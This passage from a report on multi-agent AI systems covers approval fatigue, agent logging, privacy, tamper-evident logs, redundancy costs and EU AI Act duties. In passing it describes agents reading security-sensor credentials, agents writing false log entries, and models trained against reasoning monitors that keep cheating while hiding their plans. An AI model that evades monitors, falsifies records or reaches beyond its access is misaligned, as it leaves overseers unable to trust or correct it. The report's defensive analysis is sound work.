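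Groups of agents can also overload reviewers with requests for permission. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes a five-agent workflow that turns one operation into five approval requests. Reviewers who see too many requests start to approve them unread, and an attacker can time a dangerous request for a busy period. If unanswered requests go ahead automatically after two hours, the attacker can submit one on a Friday evening. Rejecting unanswered requests is safer, provided that stopping the operation does no harm.

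A single approval request for the whole operation would tire the reviewer less, but it can hide what the agents will do. "Update customer record" might cover a direct change to a live database and a payment by another agent. A better compromise is to let harmless reads go ahead without approval and show the reviewer every step that changes something, whichever agent performs it.

### A store that everyone wants to read

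Records of agents' work contain whatever data the agents handle. Srikumar and Nguyen give the example of a bank whose agents verify new customers' identities and retrieve their credit histories. A full log of that work is a second copy of the bank's most sensitive data, and the engineers who debug the agents may not be entitled to see it.

To protect privacy, Google initially recorded the name of each procedure that a program called but not the data it passed. For agents, Seyedghorban and colleagues offer the option of recording a short preview or hash instead of the full prompt. Neither a preview nor a hash is completely private. A preview may include a name, and anyone can identify a short, predictable text from its hash by hashing likely candidates. Both also remove detail that an engineer would need to find a mistake in an agent's reasoning.

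Personal data is hard to delete when the records hold many copies of it. In the tests by Yu and colleagues, the records of LangGraph, a popular agent framework, held about eight copies of content from the input files. Database pages and text encoding disguised many of the copies, so an operator who searched the raw files for a customer's document could miss some of them. Storing each piece of content once therefore helps with privacy as well as cost.

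A central store makes it easy to join the records of several agents, which is necessary for attributing failures. But it also gives an intruder a single target, and the whole store can fail at once. The intruder may be one of the agents being observed, as when agents at OpenAI read credentials for its security sensors. If the store depends on the same network or login system as the agents, one outage can stop the agents and also prevent the store from recording why.

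Distributed logs keep each member's records on its own machine, so one breach exposes less and the loss of one machine leaves the other records intact. But the operator often needs the records of the member that failed, and a member that controls its own log can alter it.

A tamper-evident log makes alterations detectable. Each entry includes a hash of the entry before it, so changing an old entry breaks the link to the next one. An intruder could recalculate all the later hashes, so the operator regularly sends the latest hash to a separate system that the agents cannot reach. The hashes add little data, since a typical one takes up 32 bytes. If the operator keeps the content elsewhere and puts only a randomised hash of it in the chain, they can delete a customer's data without breaking the chain.

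Such a log proves that nobody has changed an entry since it was written, but not that the entry was true. The false entries in the July transcripts would have passed the check if the agents had written them at the time. An operator with a limited budget would do well to keep bulky content on the members' own machines, have a gateway that the agents do not control record their actions, and send that small chained record to a separate store.

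Published security guidance offers limited help. Nguyen and colleagues scored 16 security frameworks against 193 threats to groups of agents on a scale from 1 to 3, with 2 as the expected minimum, and data leakage averaged 1.34. Their wider list of threats includes "telemetry blind spots". They describe trace viewers that show each agent's tool calls separately, so no screen shows the full sequence across agents. A reviewer sees "Analyze data" and has to expand several views to find out what that involved.

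The list of threats is useful for checking a design but does not show how often the threats occur. A language model generated the candidate threats, and the first expert review relied on one certified professional. The coverage scores are also hard to interpret, because the abstract states that no framework covers a majority of any category but also that the best one covers 65.3 per cent overall.

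### When monitoring changes the record

Training a model against a monitor that reads its written reasoning can make that reasoning less reliable as evidence. If training penalises every run in which the monitor finds a plan to cheat, the model can avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by not writing the plan down, and a reward based only on the monitor's verdict favours both equally. The model may then keep cheating while its written reasoning looks cleaner. Developers can reduce this risk by using the monitor to raise alarms without feeding its verdicts back into training, but they then lose a convenient training signal.

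The record can also become less informative for other reasons. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's documentation describes a "substantial decrease" in how well its written reasoning reveals its behaviour, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

Fortune (2026) links the problem to the model's design, which lets it do part of its reasoning without natural language. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues objected that the first press report on the design had caused undue alarm, and pointed to limits the company had set. Even if they are right, transcripts omit any reasoning the model does without natural language, and buying more storage does not recover it.

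OpenAI has added monitoring to all tool use in Astra's public deployment, "with significant compute cost", but gives no figure. Records of actions are more valuable when an agent's reasoning is less readable, because they do not depend on what the agent writes.

### Spare members, mixed models and idle capacity

Graceful degradation costs money even when nothing fails. Suppose a group needs eight working members and each member works with probability 0.9. The last column includes a 2 per cent chance that one shared fault disables every member.

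| Members | Extra cost | Chance that eight or more work | With the shared fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 43.0% | 42.2% |
| 9 | 12.5% | 77.5% | 75.9% |
| 10 | 25% | 93.0% | 91.1% |
| 11 | 37.5% | 98.1% | 96.2% |
| 12 | 50% | 99.6% | 97.6% |
| 13 | 62.5% | 99.9% | 97.9% |

The first two spares are well worth having, but once the shared fault is included, the thirteenth member adds only 0.3 percentage points, and no number of identical spares raises the group above 98 per cent.

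Mixing different models would raise that limit, but the alternatives may be less accurate. In the earlier voting example, three copies of a model that is wrong 10 per cent of the time, with 30 per cent of its errors shared, gave a wrong majority in 4.4 per cent of cases. Replacing two of the copies with different models whose errors are fully independent lowers that figure to 3.6 per cent if the new models are each wrong 12 per cent of the time, but raises it to 4.8 per cent if they are each wrong 15 per cent of the time. The break-even error rate is about 14 per cent, and it would be lower for real models, since their errors are not independent. The operator also has to test and maintain prompts for three models instead of one.

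Running below full load is the simplest protection. Work that keeps ten servers at 80 per cent of capacity needs 16 servers at 50 per cent. Complete safety from metastable failure can require much more spare capacity. The simulated server described earlier normally received 5 requests a second but was entirely safe only below about 1.7, so carrying the same work safely would take three servers. A change in software can replace a good deal of this hardware. Cutting the retries from five to two would reduce the requirement to one and a half servers.

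Running language-model agents near full load may add too little output to be worthwhile. In one XPerf test, raising the load on a coding agent from 3.38 to 4.5 requests a minute increased the number of model calls in progress by 83 per cent, but output by only 11 per cent. Each call builds on the text of the previous ones, and the server normally saves its work on that text. When memory runs short, it discards that work and has to repeat it. An operator who kept to the lower rate would give up about a tenth of the output in exchange for a shorter queue and some room for a surge.

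Interchangeable members can also be less efficient. *Benchmarking LLM Serving Systems for Agentic AI Workloads with XPerf* compares two ways of dividing calls among four copies of a model. Sending each new call to the next copy in turn produced 2.26 times the output of a single copy. Keeping all of a task's calls on one copy where possible produced 3.61 times, because the copy could reuse its earlier work. If a copy fails, however, another has to rebuild the context of every task the failed copy held. Keeping each task on one copy is probably still the right choice here, since rebuilding takes extra computation but loses no information that the agent has kept.

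### Full or selective coverage

Srikumar and Nguyen recommend that companies log at "the right level of detail, not every reasoning step and tool call", and monitor more heavily where the stakes are higher. An agent that summarises meetings needs less monitoring than one that runs compliance checks on a loan. They cite network security, where engineers learned to log perhaps one packet in a thousand. Being selective also leaves less personal data to protect and fewer alerts for staff to dismiss.

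This argument works well for reading records but is weaker for making them, because an operator has to assign the risk levels in advance, and a low-risk agent can take on a new role after meeting other agents, as the main coordinator did in July. Alibaba's engineers had a similar problem with discarded traces. Keeping agents' traces now costs little enough that saving money is seldom a good reason to discard them straight away.

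Privacy is a better reason to limit recording. A company can address much of that concern by keeping full records only briefly, near where they are created and with strict limits on access, and keeping only a record of actions for longer. It can run a cheap automated check on everything and reserve the expensive checks for flagged runs, high-stakes work and a changing random sample. Because it keeps full records only briefly, however, it may discover a silent failure only after deleting the full record.

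Some engineers would rather restrict what agents can do than monitor them. Srikumar and Nguyen reply that restrictions work only for failures somebody has predicted. The two approaches also support each other, because an operator who limits agents to one communication channel has only that channel to record.

### What developers record and what the law requires

Practice lags behind these proposals. Wang and colleagues' review of agent logging cites a 2026 Deloitte survey in which 74 per cent of companies expected to make at least moderate use of AI agents within two years, but only 21 per cent said they had a mature way of governing them. The companies were rating themselves, so the second figure may be too high. The review also found that most logging methods work from inside the agents' software, and only a few combine this with a recorder at the system's boundaries.

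Hosting platforms can give developers even less information. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) examines Agentverse, a service that runs agents for their developers. The service offers no tracing across agents, no alerts for unusual behaviour and no searchable history, only a log that drops its oldest entries as new ones arrive. A developer who learns of a failure late might find its record already deleted.

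The European Union's AI Act will require high-risk systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness or screen job applicants, to be able to log events automatically, including events that help to identify risks. Providers and the organisations that use these systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. People must also be able to oversee these systems effectively and stop them.

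These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved the dates for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to uses the Act lists, including credit and recruitment, and the later one to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

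The Act does not specify how much of the traffic between agents a log must contain. If a company kept everything from a fleet that produced 560 GB a day, six months of records would total about 100 terabytes and cost roughly $51,000 a month to store at the price used for Alibaba's traces. Removing duplicates as effectively as Yu and colleagues did in their tests would cut that to between $1,600 and $11,000 a month.
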